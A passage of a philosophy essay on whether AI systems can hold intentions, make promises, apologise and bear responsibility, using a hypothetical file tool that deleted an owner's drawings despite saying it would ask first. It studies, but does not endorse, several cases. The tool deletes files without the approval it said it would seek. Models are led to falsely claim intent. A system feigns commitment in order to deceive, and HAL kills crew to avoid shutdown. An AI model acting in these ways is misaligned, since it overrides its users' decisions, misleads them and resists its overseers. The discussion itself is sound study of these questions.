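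So if the owner asks the software why it deleted the drawings, she should give its reply little weight as evidence about whether it ever intended to ask. But a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When he also planted a representation of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it tended to answer that it had meant the word and give a reason. Its answer depended partly on its prior states, not only on how odd the word looked. The experiment also shows how easily a model can be led to claim falsely that it intended something, and Lindsey found such self-knowledge unreliable.

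Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not apply to the systems of late 2026. We can still reuse the designs, and combining them would be most useful for the owner's purpose. The combined test would have a model state a plan, give it real tools and a long task, and change the stated plan to see whether the model's conduct changes too.

### Which thing had the intention?

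Even a clear result would not settle which entity has the beliefs and intentions. The same trained model may be holding a million conversations at once, promising in some to ask before deleting and in others to delete without asking. If all these promises belonged to the model, it would be deeply inconsistent.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, looks for a better candidate. To avoid first having to settle whether models have real beliefs, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something with the corresponding belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the four candidates that Chalmers considers for what has these states:

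- The trained model is a set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them.
- A particular piece of hardware serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another without the user noticing.
- A "virtual instance" is a running copy of one model, spread over several machines. But a conversation can switch to another model partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
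- A "thread" is the series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before it.

Chalmers favours the thread. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that he compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which also exists only as a pattern across many computers, yet people put things in it and pay for them. The comparison addresses the worry that a thread may seem too insubstantial to have intentions. On List's similar account, free will would belong to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person, not her brain, makes a choice.

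On the thread view, if the record of the owner's conversation, including the promise, was passed from step to step until the files were deleted, the same thread made the promise and broke it. But if the software started the overnight clean-up as a fresh session that received only the instruction "free up space", one thread promised and another deleted, and neither went back on anything. The two threads are related in the same way as the records company's account manager and its technician. If anything broke its word, it was the larger product that includes both threads. That product would need some way of carrying commitments from one session to the next before it made sense to say that it intended to keep them.

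Congdon doubts that threads are as unified as this suggests. Some products send each message to whichever of several internal models seems most suitable, and one could alternate between two companies' models word by word and probably still get coherent text. He also notes that a user can tell the model to act as a villain, or as a programming tool that outputs only code, and its quasi-beliefs change at once. He thinks a state that one instruction can reverse is better described as a prediction that fits the context than as a psychological state. But being so easily reversed doesn't seem enough to rule out a psychological state, since a single remark from the owner can also make the employee drop an intention, although she needs a reason to drop it and the model may need only a cue.

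*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates the mind in the character instead. On this view, the character belongs to no particular model but emerges in the conversation, sustained by the user and one or more models. This fits how people talk about their chatbots, which they often name. It also makes criticism more awkward, because the user has helped to create what she is criticising. If the owner spent the afternoon treating the software as a scrupulous archivist, she partly created the archivist who promised to ask. That character may have vanished once she closed the window and the clean-up began.

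The philosopher Grace Helton argues that whoever has a belief ought to revise it in the face of strong contrary evidence. Since nobody ought to do what they are unable to do, she concludes that a state its holder cannot revise is not a belief. This raises a further difficulty for AI systems, because the numbers that make up a trained model normally stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to examples and corrections within a conversation. They allow that Helton's argument might then count the temporary states of a conversation as beliefs, but not what the model has stored permanently. If so, the system can respond to criticism only through states that end with the conversation.

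That results from how companies build these systems, and they can build them differently. Chiappetta and Mahari argue in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) that memory, planning depth and access to tools determine how far a system behaves like something with intentions. They propose to score systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment (whether a plan survives interruption) and coherence, and to average the scores. Nobody has yet validated the test, and the average can hide a low score on temporal commitment, which matters most here. A system that scored 0 on temporal commitment and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest of the five levels.

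The owner can hold the software to an intention that is only modestly persistent. If the software saved her instruction to ask first, reloaded it before every job and reliably stopped when it reached a file she had not approved, she would have good grounds for saying that it intended to ask, at least in the sense used by a realist like List. If it then deleted her drawings one night without asking, she could call that a lapse.

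## Can an AI system be bound by what it says?

If a human employee had written that she would not delete any files without asking, and had then deleted the drawings, the owner could have complained without finding out what she had really intended, because what she wrote bound her. Someone who never means to keep a promise is still bound by it, and has usually done something worse than someone who meant to keep it and forgot. If the file software's words could bind it in the same way, the owner would not need to rerun the job a hundred times to learn whether any intention was behind them.

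### What a speaker owes a hearer

Philosophers of language call stating, promising, ordering and apologising "speech acts" because people do these things by saying something. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that speech acts normally change what people owe one another, and that they create obligations to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you can hold me to account in a way that the neighbours cannot. If I tell you that the bank opens on Sundays, I owe it to you to be right and to have a good reason for saying it. A negligent driver, by contrast, answers to society at large as well as to the person he injures.

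In the file case, only the owner could have waived the promise, by writing "Go ahead, you needn't ask", and only she can complain of a broken promise. A client whose house was in the drawings can complain about losing them, but nobody promised him anything. If an employee had written the system's sentence, the owner would have been right to take it as a promise, even though it doesn't contain the word, because she had just handed over the job and was being told what she could rely on. In another setting, the same sentence might have been only a forecast.

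### Speaking for someone else

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) discusses older systems, such as those that generate route directions. He argues that these systems author their own messages to a substantial degree. Google Maps, for example, could generate directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human had ever considered. But he thinks it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion. He therefore divides the author's role between the system, which supplies the words, and the person or company using it, who does the asserting or promising. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy whole wheat flour. The father doesn't know the price or the brands and leaves those details to her, but he is the one who has to answer if anyone asks why she bought the flour.

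Green and Michel hold a similar view, in which artificial speakers act as proxies for the people or corporations that designed them, but they doubt that their approach works for every kind of speech act.

On the proxy account, the firm that sells the file software promised the owner that the software would ask before deleting, and the firm broke its promise. This would suit the owner, since a firm can explain itself and pay compensation. But a proxy must speak for someone, and Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't speak for any person or company. A police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines implicitly endorses every fine, but a chatbot's developer doesn't endorse everything it generates for students and estate agents. The file software is closer to the system that issues fines, because the firm sells it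 for one job. If the firm also advertises that the software asks first, the model's sentence only repeats what the firm has already promised.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) raise a further problem for the proxy account, and Williams and Bayne take it up. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit and asserts nothing herself. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes assertions about what the person she represents believes, so she needs the abilities of any other speaker. Chatbots seem to be more than conduits, but if they are like spokespeople, we still have to explain how they can assert anything. This is a good objection to the proxy account as a description of what the software does, but it matters less for who owes the owner something. A car park can owe a driver the three hours printed on her ticket, whether or not the ticket machine has asserted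 anything.

### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for being able to assert. First, the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are. Developers may be able to give a model's outputs this function by training it to be correct. Second, the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain, this means that hearers track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

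The third condition excludes current chatbots. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that the user had punished it or that it makes assertions. A loss of credibility would probably be bad for a system only if the system were conscious or cared about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that any current chatbot meets either requirement.

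They discuss assertion, but their view applies naturally to promising too, since people who promise stake their reputations. On this view, the file software promised nothing. If the owner stops trusting it and cancels her subscription, only the firm loses. But the condition may be too strict. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still tell a nurse where he hid his money, and he wrongs her if he lies. They could reply that he, unlike a chatbot, is still the kind of being that can have something to lose.

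### Half a promise

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots fall somewhere between speaking and not speaking. When a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and she doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy as an adult would. Williams and Bayne call her a "proto-asserter" because she has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only in part. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, but with different strengths. As evidence that models have something like beliefs, they cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in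 the Age of AI*, similarly argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

Green and Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since promising and betting do not seem to come in degrees. They have a point about promises, because it is hard to say what half a promise would require the software to do. But the ability to make promises can come in degrees, and how much of it the software has may affect which complaints are fitting. The owner could correct the software without resenting it, as a parent corrects a toddler who said she would share. The owner would still have to seek compensation elsewhere, and treating the software as partly able to promise doesn't settle who should provide it.

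### Pretending that it speaks

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, because chatbots have no intention to communicate and don't follow the conventions of a language. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the same conclusion. People still learn things from chatbots, which Mallory explains as a kind of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where Crotone is. In the same way, users treat a chatbot's output as the words of a fictional character and learn about the world from it.

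Mallory denies that these users are deluded. In the best-known case, the secretary of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had watched him write ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. After exchanging a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum worried that such programs could cause delusions in normal people, but Mallory thinks the secretary was only imagining that she had someone to talk to. He limits this account to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

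On the make-believe account, a fictional assistant made the owner a fictional promise, and nobody broke a real one. She did come to believe, falsely, that the software would stop before deleting. She is like a driver whose map shows a bridge that isn't there, who can blame the publisher for the error but not for breaking its word. Williams and Bayne object that this account makes the difference between a chatbot and a calculator superficial. The owner might also object that she wasn't playing a game when she went home without backing up the drive. If the firm designed its software to give such assurances and knew that customers would rely on them, it can't excuse itself by saying everyone was pretending.

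### Löhr's dilemma

Löhr thinks that the proxy account works for simple assistants but not for more sophisticated ones. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a companion that runs the user's kitchen and takes about a year to adapt to him. Its manual warns that it will make mistakes at first. It tells the user that a film starts at eight, but this turns out to be the time in Hong Kong, and he is in Amsterdam. When he complains, it replies that it promises to be more careful. Löhr's argument runs roughly as follows:

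1. Users can describe such exchanges only in words like "said" and "promised", because they have no others.
2. These words normally ascribe commitments to a speaker and entitlements to a hearer.
3. No human being or company owes this user this particular statement or promise.
4. The chatbot does not seem able to owe him anything either.
5. So either the chatbot has not said or promised anything, and we have no words for what it does, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include it.

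Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". It differs from the responsibility gaps philosophers have discussed for self-driving cars because the missing obligation is to one particular hearer. Some critics say that crashes involving such cars may be mere accidents, for which we shouldn't look for a culprit. Löhr answers that this reasoning doesn't work for speech, because a promise that commits nobody is hard to recognise as a promise. He prefers to widen the notion of responsibility.

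The first two premises do not force this choice. People say that a clock "says" five without thinking it owes them the right time. In a footnote, Löhr allows that we might make sense of speech acts in non-normative terms, and claims only that they normally have normative consequences. If so, users can keep saying that Alexa "promised" without attaching the usual normative consequences, much as Mallory suggests. A chatbot that doesn't really speak would then be less mysterious than Löhr fears.

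### Does the company answer for a single sentence?

The third premise matters most to the owner. Löhr accepts that if a user orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the user an apology. He also holds Amazon responsible for racist outputs and for a device that keeps failing after it should have learned. But suppose the user tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the device is still learning. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for the cold food, because it did not control this error and cannot say why it happened.

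But the same kind of error could have produced the socks, and Amazon would have had no more control over it. If Amazon is responsible for the socks, it must be because of what it undertook to do for its customers. Nickel's Bart is also responsible for a purchase whose details he left to Lisa, and employers are often responsible for remarks by their sales staff that they could not have predicted. Nickel foresaw that companies might deny this. In his example, a system sells airline tickets without taking recent price rises into account, and the company claims that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar attempt by Air Canada to avoid responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger.

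Löhr could reply that a user whose companion said dinner would be ready doesn't want a refund from Amazon. But companies can also make promises to particular people, as the records company did to the owner, so the obligation being personal doesn't show that Amazon can't owe it. His premise is more convincing for remarks that no company offered to honor. If Alexa promises to cheer the user up tomorrow and then doesn't, it would be odd to complain to Amazon. There may well be a gap here, though it usually matters little.

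Löhr also gives too much weight to the fact that the device is still learning. In another of his examples, the user asks for a lasagne recipe and mentions that five friends are coming. The assistant's recipe serves two and isn't vegan, although the user is. A new assistant might have had no chance to learn that he is vegan, but he had just told it how many guests to expect. It also didn't need to learn his habits to turn the oven on at six. The file software might have had to learn which old drawings the owner would miss, but that was a reason to ask her. Learning would be a better excuse if she had approved two hundred earlier requests without looking at them, because that would have taught the software that asking made no difference. She would then share responsibility for what happened.

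The warning in the manual does lower what users may reasonably expect. An employee who says "I'll try, but I'm new" has promised less than one who says "I will". A firm that wants the benefit of such a warning should include it in the assurances its software generates.

We can widen the notion of responsibility without treating chatbots as people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can split up and confer for practical purposes. They suggest, for example, that the law could make it easier for AI systems to enter contracts by creating an "individual" that others can sanction. If the file software had this status and some money of its own, the owner might recover her losses from it. But the status wouldn't give the software any understanding of what it had promised.

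### Can a chatbot apologise?

When the owner complains, the model will probably generate an apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) report opening a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that one of its earlier answers had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and would provide correct information this time, even though the user had not yet said what the question was about.

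Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, including accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principles at stake and feeling appropriate emotions. The tenth is a commitment to reform, which the offender keeps by resisting later temptations to do the same thing. Smith offers this as an ideal, so an apology can fall short of it and still be genuine. But Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot genuinely apologise at all, and that their output is at most like the recorded message in which a bank apologises for keeping callers on hold.

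Their main reason is that someone who accepts an apology assumes that the offender can make a credible commitment to do better. They argue that chatbots lack the beliefs, intentions and plans this requires, and that many keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes the window. Even if a chatbot later does better, this doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to change. They also deny that it helps to pretend a chatbot is sorry, because this tells users only about an imaginary character, whereas users can learn about the world by pretending that it is making statements.

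Better memory would answer part of this argument. If the software saved an instruction to ask while generating "I'm sorry, I'll ask next time", and it stopped asking once an investigator deleted that instruction, then what it did during the apology had shaped its later conduct. It wouldn't matter that the instruction was stored outside the model, since people also put notes on their monitors to help them keep their resolutions.

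But the software might save such a note whenever anyone complained. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologise whether or not the complaint is justified. The owner could test this by complaining about a deletion that never happened. If the software disputed false complaints and changed its conduct after true ones, its apologies would at least be informative. Magnus and colleagues accept that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, but they would not call this remorse. Reflection would still be missing. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti says that chatbots adapt to what users type but do not reflect on norms and redirect their conduct accordingly.

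Retraining would do less to make the apology genuine. If the firm uses the owner's complaint to train a new model that asks more reliably, she gets the reform she wanted, but it is the firm that decides on the reform and carries it out. The model that generated the apology might no longer be in use by then. The firm would therefore be better placed than the software to apologise. The firm should also be wary of letting the software generate "This will never happen again", because on the proxy account the firm would be making that promise to every customer who complained.

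### Only one side keeps score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score in Brandom's sense. The person decides whether an output is correct, people bear the consequences of relying on it, and it has significance only if a person takes it up. On this view, the owner can judge that the deletion contradicted the software's assurance, but the software made no commitment and the failure was not its mistake. This supports the engineer who recorded a defect and refused to go further. Fenoglio holds the people who endorse and deploy a system accountable. They might include the owner as well as the firm, since the owner gave the software access to her drive.

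The claim about human uptake is too strong. If two companies' AI agents agree on a delivery date overnight, the companies may be bound before anyone reads the messages. Fenoglio could say that the companies took up the outputs in advance by putting the agents in charge. But then uptake can be a general authorisation, which is close to Nickel's view.

Fenoglio also says that greater capability would not change the asymmetry, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. Chatbots already defend and retract claims when users challenge them, but no behavioural test can show that a system occupies such a position, just as skill with a whistle doesn't show that someone is the referee.

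This is true of referees, because someone has to appoint them. But a person's promises can bind her without anyone appointing her, and the autistic employee's colleagues could not cancel hers by leaving her out of the scorekeeping. So we can't decide whether people should treat AI systems as scorekeepers from the fact that they don't do so now. We would have to consider what the systems can do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the position he describes. Those institutions would have to make the system itself bear the consequences when people stopped trusting its word, and Butlin and Viebahn think something with no interests can't bear them.

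## Can an AI system itself be accountable for what it does?

Suppose nobody was careless on the night the drawings disappeared. The firm had tested its software thoroughly, the owner had followed the instructions, and the deletion came from an odd combination of file names that no reasonable test would have covered. If an employee had deleted the drawings after promising to ask first, the owner could have blamed the employee. With the software, the owner has lost just as much but may have nobody to blame, unless she can blame the software itself.

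### A harm with nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. In a passage that List quotes, he says that people traditionally held manufacturers and operators responsible for what their machines did. But nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so he thought it wrong to hold its manufacturer or operator responsible. Society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

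Being unable to predict a harm is a weaker excuse than Matthias suggests, and List also doubts that it is enough. Someone who lets a half-trained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but that doesn't excuse him. If the firm knew that its software sometimes did surprising things, it had a reason to make deleted files recoverable. There is a responsibility gap only if the people involved could not predict the harm and also took reasonable precautions.

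List uses a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, which has three parts:

- A "merely minimal agent", meaning something that can act but is not fit to bear responsibility, does something.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- If a normal human being had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible.

The first part separates responsibility gaps from natural disasters. If a flood had destroyed the drawings, the owner would also have had nobody to blame, but nothing would have acted.

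List says people can have the same three roles in an AI system's conduct as in a company's: enacting, authorising and designing. In the file case, the owner started the software and gave it access to her drive, and the firm designed and supplied it. As with companies, he sees no guarantee that their combined responsibility will equal what a human employee would have borne alone.

List compares designers to parents, who help to make their children what they are but are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison understates designers' responsibility, because designers, unlike parents, can test a thousand copies of what they make before releasing it, and they sell the result. But List's argument requires only that creating something does not make one responsible for everything it later does.

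As with the ferry company, it doesn't follow that the software is responsible just because nobody else is. List points out that nobody holds a hurricane responsible for the damage it does. For responsibility, he requires something close to Pettit's conditions of judgment, information and control, and he thinks a system can pursue goals without coming close to meeting those conditions.

### Does the gap need filling?

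Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that there are no responsibility gaps. They say that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so blame cannot be fitting when there is nobody to blame.

This argument works against anyone who says that blame is fitting but has no possible target. But Himmelreich's definition requires only that a human being would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that this is the wrong comparison, and call it "the anthropomorphic mistake". If the software is not a moral agent, we should compare it to a young child. If a toddler had climbed onto the desk and deleted the drawings by banging on the keyboard, nobody would think that blame was fitting but had no target.

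They also explain why gaps seem more common than they are. People often assume too quickly that someone deserves blame for a harm, forgetting that everyone may have a good excuse. People also overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he could have decided not to get into it. Similarly, if a factory machine injures someone, the workers running it may have an excuse, while the safety officers who failed to install a guard do not. Anyone who uses an AI system to avoid blame is also to blame for doing so.

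Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, likewise denies that AI creates a special kind of responsibility gap. On this view, the trouble is either the familiar "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, or a case of group responsibility. AI adds new things for people to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should worry instead about "control gaps". A system has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. It then exposes people to more risk than is acceptable from that kind of system, and those who build, maintain and regulate it have a duty to close the gap. They could turn the system into a moral agent, give people meaningful control over it, or use ordinary safety engineering. For example, if the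 file software kept every deleted file for thirty days, its control gap would be much smaller, but the software would not be any more fit to be blamed.

This is good advice, and the owner would probably have preferred getting her drawings back to having someone to blame. Some harms will still happen when everyone has done their duty, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call these accidents. They are right that failing to find a culprit doesn't prove that one exists. But they mostly assume that machines are not moral agents, so their argument leaves open whether a more capable system could be a culprit.

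### Accountability without responsibility

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a system can be accountable without being responsible. In their view, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm, whether or not it has a mind. They mention search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives while treating the search as a game. Such a dog is the source of something good but is not morally responsible for it.

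The file software plausibly meets these conditions. If it does, it is "accountable" in the sense that people can identify it as the source of the harm and respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This is useful because investigators can withdraw a dangerous system without first deciding whether it has intentions or finding a human culprit.

But the owner wanted to know whether she could blame the software or demand that it make amends. An engineer can trace a flood to a faulty valve and replace it without supposing that the valve owes anyone anything. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a valve, unlike the software, does not adapt its own rules. That makes the software harder to control, but it is not obvious why resentment toward it would therefore be fitting. Their notion of accountability is closer to assessment, together with permission to act on the result.

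### Building systems that could answer for themselves

List would extend his proposal for licensing companies to autonomous AI systems. Regulators would allow them in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, were fit to be held responsible. He says there should also be money or insurance to pay for any harm. He wants to prevent companies from handing risky decisions to AI systems and then saying "the algorithm did it". Where it is unrealistic to make a system responsible, he suggests making its owners or operators pay for harms even if they were not at fault.

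A transfer of liability would compensate the owner, but it would not show that anyone had wronged her. Someone who agrees in advance to pay for accidents is not to blame for every accident. Any gap in moral responsibility would remain after the transfer, though it may matter much less to the owner once she can pay for new drawings.

Making the system a moral agent would fill the gap. List argues that some systems will need to make moral judgments anyway, because nobody can anticipate every situation. For example, a self-driving car may have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into the mirror of a parked vehicle. Engineers could write moral constraints into the car's program, which would make its behaviour easier to check, but moral norms are very hard to write down completely. They could instead train the car on thousands of situations labelled with the right response, which might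 capture human judgments better but would make its reliability harder to check in advance.

List also recommends an "ethical black box", an idea from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would record what a system sensed and what was happening inside it. In the file case, it might show that the model had received a list with only one copy of the drawings before it issued the delete command. That would rule out the excuse that the model lacked this information, but it would not show that the model had ever judged the deletion to be wrong.

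A regulator would therefore need a way to tell a moral agent from a system that has only learned which answers people approve of. One of List's referees noted that people may be able to argue with a company about right and wrong only because they can argue with its members. List replies that an AI system could be open to such argument through a different mechanism. That may be true, but a regulator would still have to know what to test for.

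### A test of commitment

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system is accountable when it has strong enough commitments to the norms that matter in its line of work. He draws on Bilgrami's idea that something can have a commitment and still fail to live up to it. He doubts that researchers will soon be able to identify beliefs and intentions from a model's internal activity, so he proposes testing for a capacity that they can detect in behaviour.

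Fleig-Goldstein calls this capacity "meta-reflection". Any system has constraints, which are facts about it that make a task harder. A person may be tired or hungry, and a language model may have misleading text in its context. When its constraints change, a system with meta-reflection still does the task as well as the new ones allow, often by finding a new way to do it. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to a goal.

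To test the file software, an investigator would:

1. Choose a goal and a way to measure it, such as deleting no file that the owner has not approved.
2. Change something that makes the goal harder or easier to achieve. She might fill the drive until new work cannot be saved, block the software's messages to the owner, or insert a note that says "She always agrees in the end".
3. See whether the software adapts. It might try another way to reach the owner, or leave the drive full and report the problem. If she gives it a faster way to ask, it should use it.
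4. Keep changing the conditions until the software fails. The conditions under which it fails mark the limits of its commitment.

Changing the colour of the folders would not be a useful test, because it shouldn't make asking harder. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes meta-reflection from general robustness for this reason.

The limits matter because commitments come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is on the menu, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All three are committed to some extent. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another only if whatever defeats it would also defeat the other, but not vice versa. So he doesn't rank a vegan who gives in to hunger against one who gives in to politeness.

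The same test can separate weakness from a principle with an exception. Two people may both eat meat on the island, but only the first thinks it is wrong. With more willpower, the first might stop, while the second would carry on because she saw nothing to resist. In the file case, software that deletes unapproved files only when the drive is full may be failing to follow its rule, or following a rule with an exception for full drives. The owner could complain of a lapse if the software failed to follow its rule, but she should object to the rule itself if it contains the exception.

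Fleig-Goldstein then considers how the cause of a failure affects how we should judge it. Suppose a driver misses a new speed limit. If another car was overtaking him dangerously as he passed the sign, his mistake is excusable. If he was upset about work, it is forgivable, and he deserves a ticket but can keep his licence. If he was drunk, and does it twice more, he has shown that he isn't competent to drive. The judgment depends roughly on whether the agent could reasonably improve. People know how to judge tired and drunk drivers, but they will have to decide how to judge an AI system that, for example, overlooks information in the middle of a long text.

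He believes that language models already have real but limited commitments. For example, GPT-3 would often agree when a user told it that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. This is weak evidence, since a model could learn to resist one kind of false correction and still accept many others, and developers replaced both models long ago. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and then drew another. He considers a system less competent if it cannot correct an error that someone has pointed out.

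### Is persistence enough?

Fleig-Goldstein accepts that his view attributes commitments to simple things. A smart toaster that went to fetch bread, and ordered more when the bread box was empty, would be committed to making toast. Even a stream that takes a new path downhill might have a very weak commitment. He says this is harmless because weak commitments don't make something responsible.

But a system can be strongly committed to a goal and still not be accountable. A guided missile that stays on target through bad weather and jamming does very well on the test, yet nobody would blame it for hitting a school. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that the missile is committed to the wrong kind of goal, since accountability requires a commitment to moral norms. This seems right, but then the test has to show which norm a system follows as well as how persistently it follows it.

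The file software might ask before deleting because it has learned that asking earns good ratings. Fleig-Goldstein would still count this as a commitment to asking. He says the same of a system that recycles only to win people's trust and later deceive them. Yet if resentment is a response to another's ill will or indifference, as Strawson thought, the owner needs to know whether the software was indifferent to her all along. An investigator could look for evidence by changing the ratings so that asking lowers them. If the software kept asking, ratings were not its only reason. The test can help here, but only if someone has first thought of the rival goal.

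If someone does something vile out of a complete lack of concern for others, and there is no prospect of reform, Fleig-Goldstein would rather call that person incompetent than irredeemably blameworthy. On his view, we may lock the person up for everyone's safety, but not because they deserve it. Many people will find this hard to accept about a human being. It is more attractive for AI systems, since the sensible response when correcting software never works is to stop using it.

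### What HAL would need

Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, asks what a machine would need in order to be guilty of a crime. HAL is the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its spaceship's crew. In law, murder requires a guilty mind, which can consist of purposes and beliefs. Dennett thought many programs already had simple versions of these. He credited the chess computer Deep Blue, not its designers, with winning a game against world champion Garry Kasparov, just as Kasparov, not his teachers, deserved the credit for winning the match.

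Dennett argues that moral responsibility also requires an agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice, criticise and change its bad habits. Deep Blue kept track of which moves it had examined, but its designers had fixed that policy in advance. It could not discuss the themes in its own play or criticise how it evaluated positions. HAL, by contrast, says it has suspicions it cannot put out of its mind.

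What current language models say about their own workings is often unreliable, as the evidence on their stated reasons showed, so their ability to discuss their mistakes at length doesn't establish that they have what Deep Blue lacked. A change in conduct would be a better sign. Suppose the file software reviewed its own log, found that it had started to treat the owner's silence as approval, and stopped doing so before anyone complained. It would then have done something close to what Dennett describes, whether or not it could talk about it.

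So Dennett's requirement rules out simple systems, but not AI systems as such. He considers the excuses HAL's lawyer might offer, which HAL would need only if it could have been responsible. The lawyer might argue that HAL acted in self-defence, because the crew planned to disconnect it and it may not have known that this was reversible. The lawyer might also argue that HAL was insane, or that its training amounted to brainwashing.

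### Does a responsible agent have to feel?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are like the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which act as people do but feel nothing. In her view, moral agents must be sentient, because only a being that can feel pain and pleasure understands what it means to cause them. The file software may predict that losing the drawings will distress the owner, but if it has never felt anything, it does not know what is bad about distress.

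Dennett's essay suggests a reply. The law doesn't require murderers to feel guilt or remorse, and a killer is no less guilty for being calm. Dennett says that Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind. But Spock can presumably be hurt. Véliz could accept that someone can be guilty without feeling much at the time, since this doesn't show that a being that has never felt anything could understand harm.

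A better reply is that some wrongs don't depend on causing pain. If the software wronged the owner, it did so partly by making a decision that was hers to make. She would have had the same complaint even if she hadn't missed the drawings. It is easier to imagine a system without feelings understanding who is entitled to decide something than understanding grief. Véliz could answer that entitlements matter only because they protect beings who can suffer or flourish, but she would still have to show that respecting an entitlement requires first-hand knowledge of what it protects.

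### Engineered values

In a 2019 paper, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of its history. They draw on Alfred Mele's work on manipulation. If someone secretly gave a kind woman a cruel person's values overnight, we would hesitate to blame her for acting on them the next morning. She could reason and control herself as well as anyone, but the values would not be hers in the way responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in a similar position because they get their values from engineers.

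Dennett would disagree. He imagines a machine with a completely invented past, like the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. He says it should have the same moral standing as a being that had really lived that life, because it would have the same abilities and tendencies. This contradicts Hakli and Mäkelä's claim but does not refute it, since they think two agents with the same capacities can differ in responsibility because of how they came to be that way.

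Children do not choose their first values either, and their parents work hard to instil them. Hakli and Mäkelä can say that children later examine these values for themselves, whereas the woman in Mele's case had no chance to. Dennett's remarks about brainwashing suggest a similar distinction. He says that training does not diminish responsibility if the trainee can still "think for himself" afterwards, meaning that he can still change his mind in response to new evidence and arguments.

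If this is right, the objection is strongest against a system whose makers decide its values and can change them at the next update. It is weaker against a system that has had time to question its initial values and can reject some of them. Yet developers have good safety reasons not to let systems reject the values they were given. A developer that prevents this, even for safety, takes on more of the responsibility for what those values lead to.

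### Starting from how people treat AI systems

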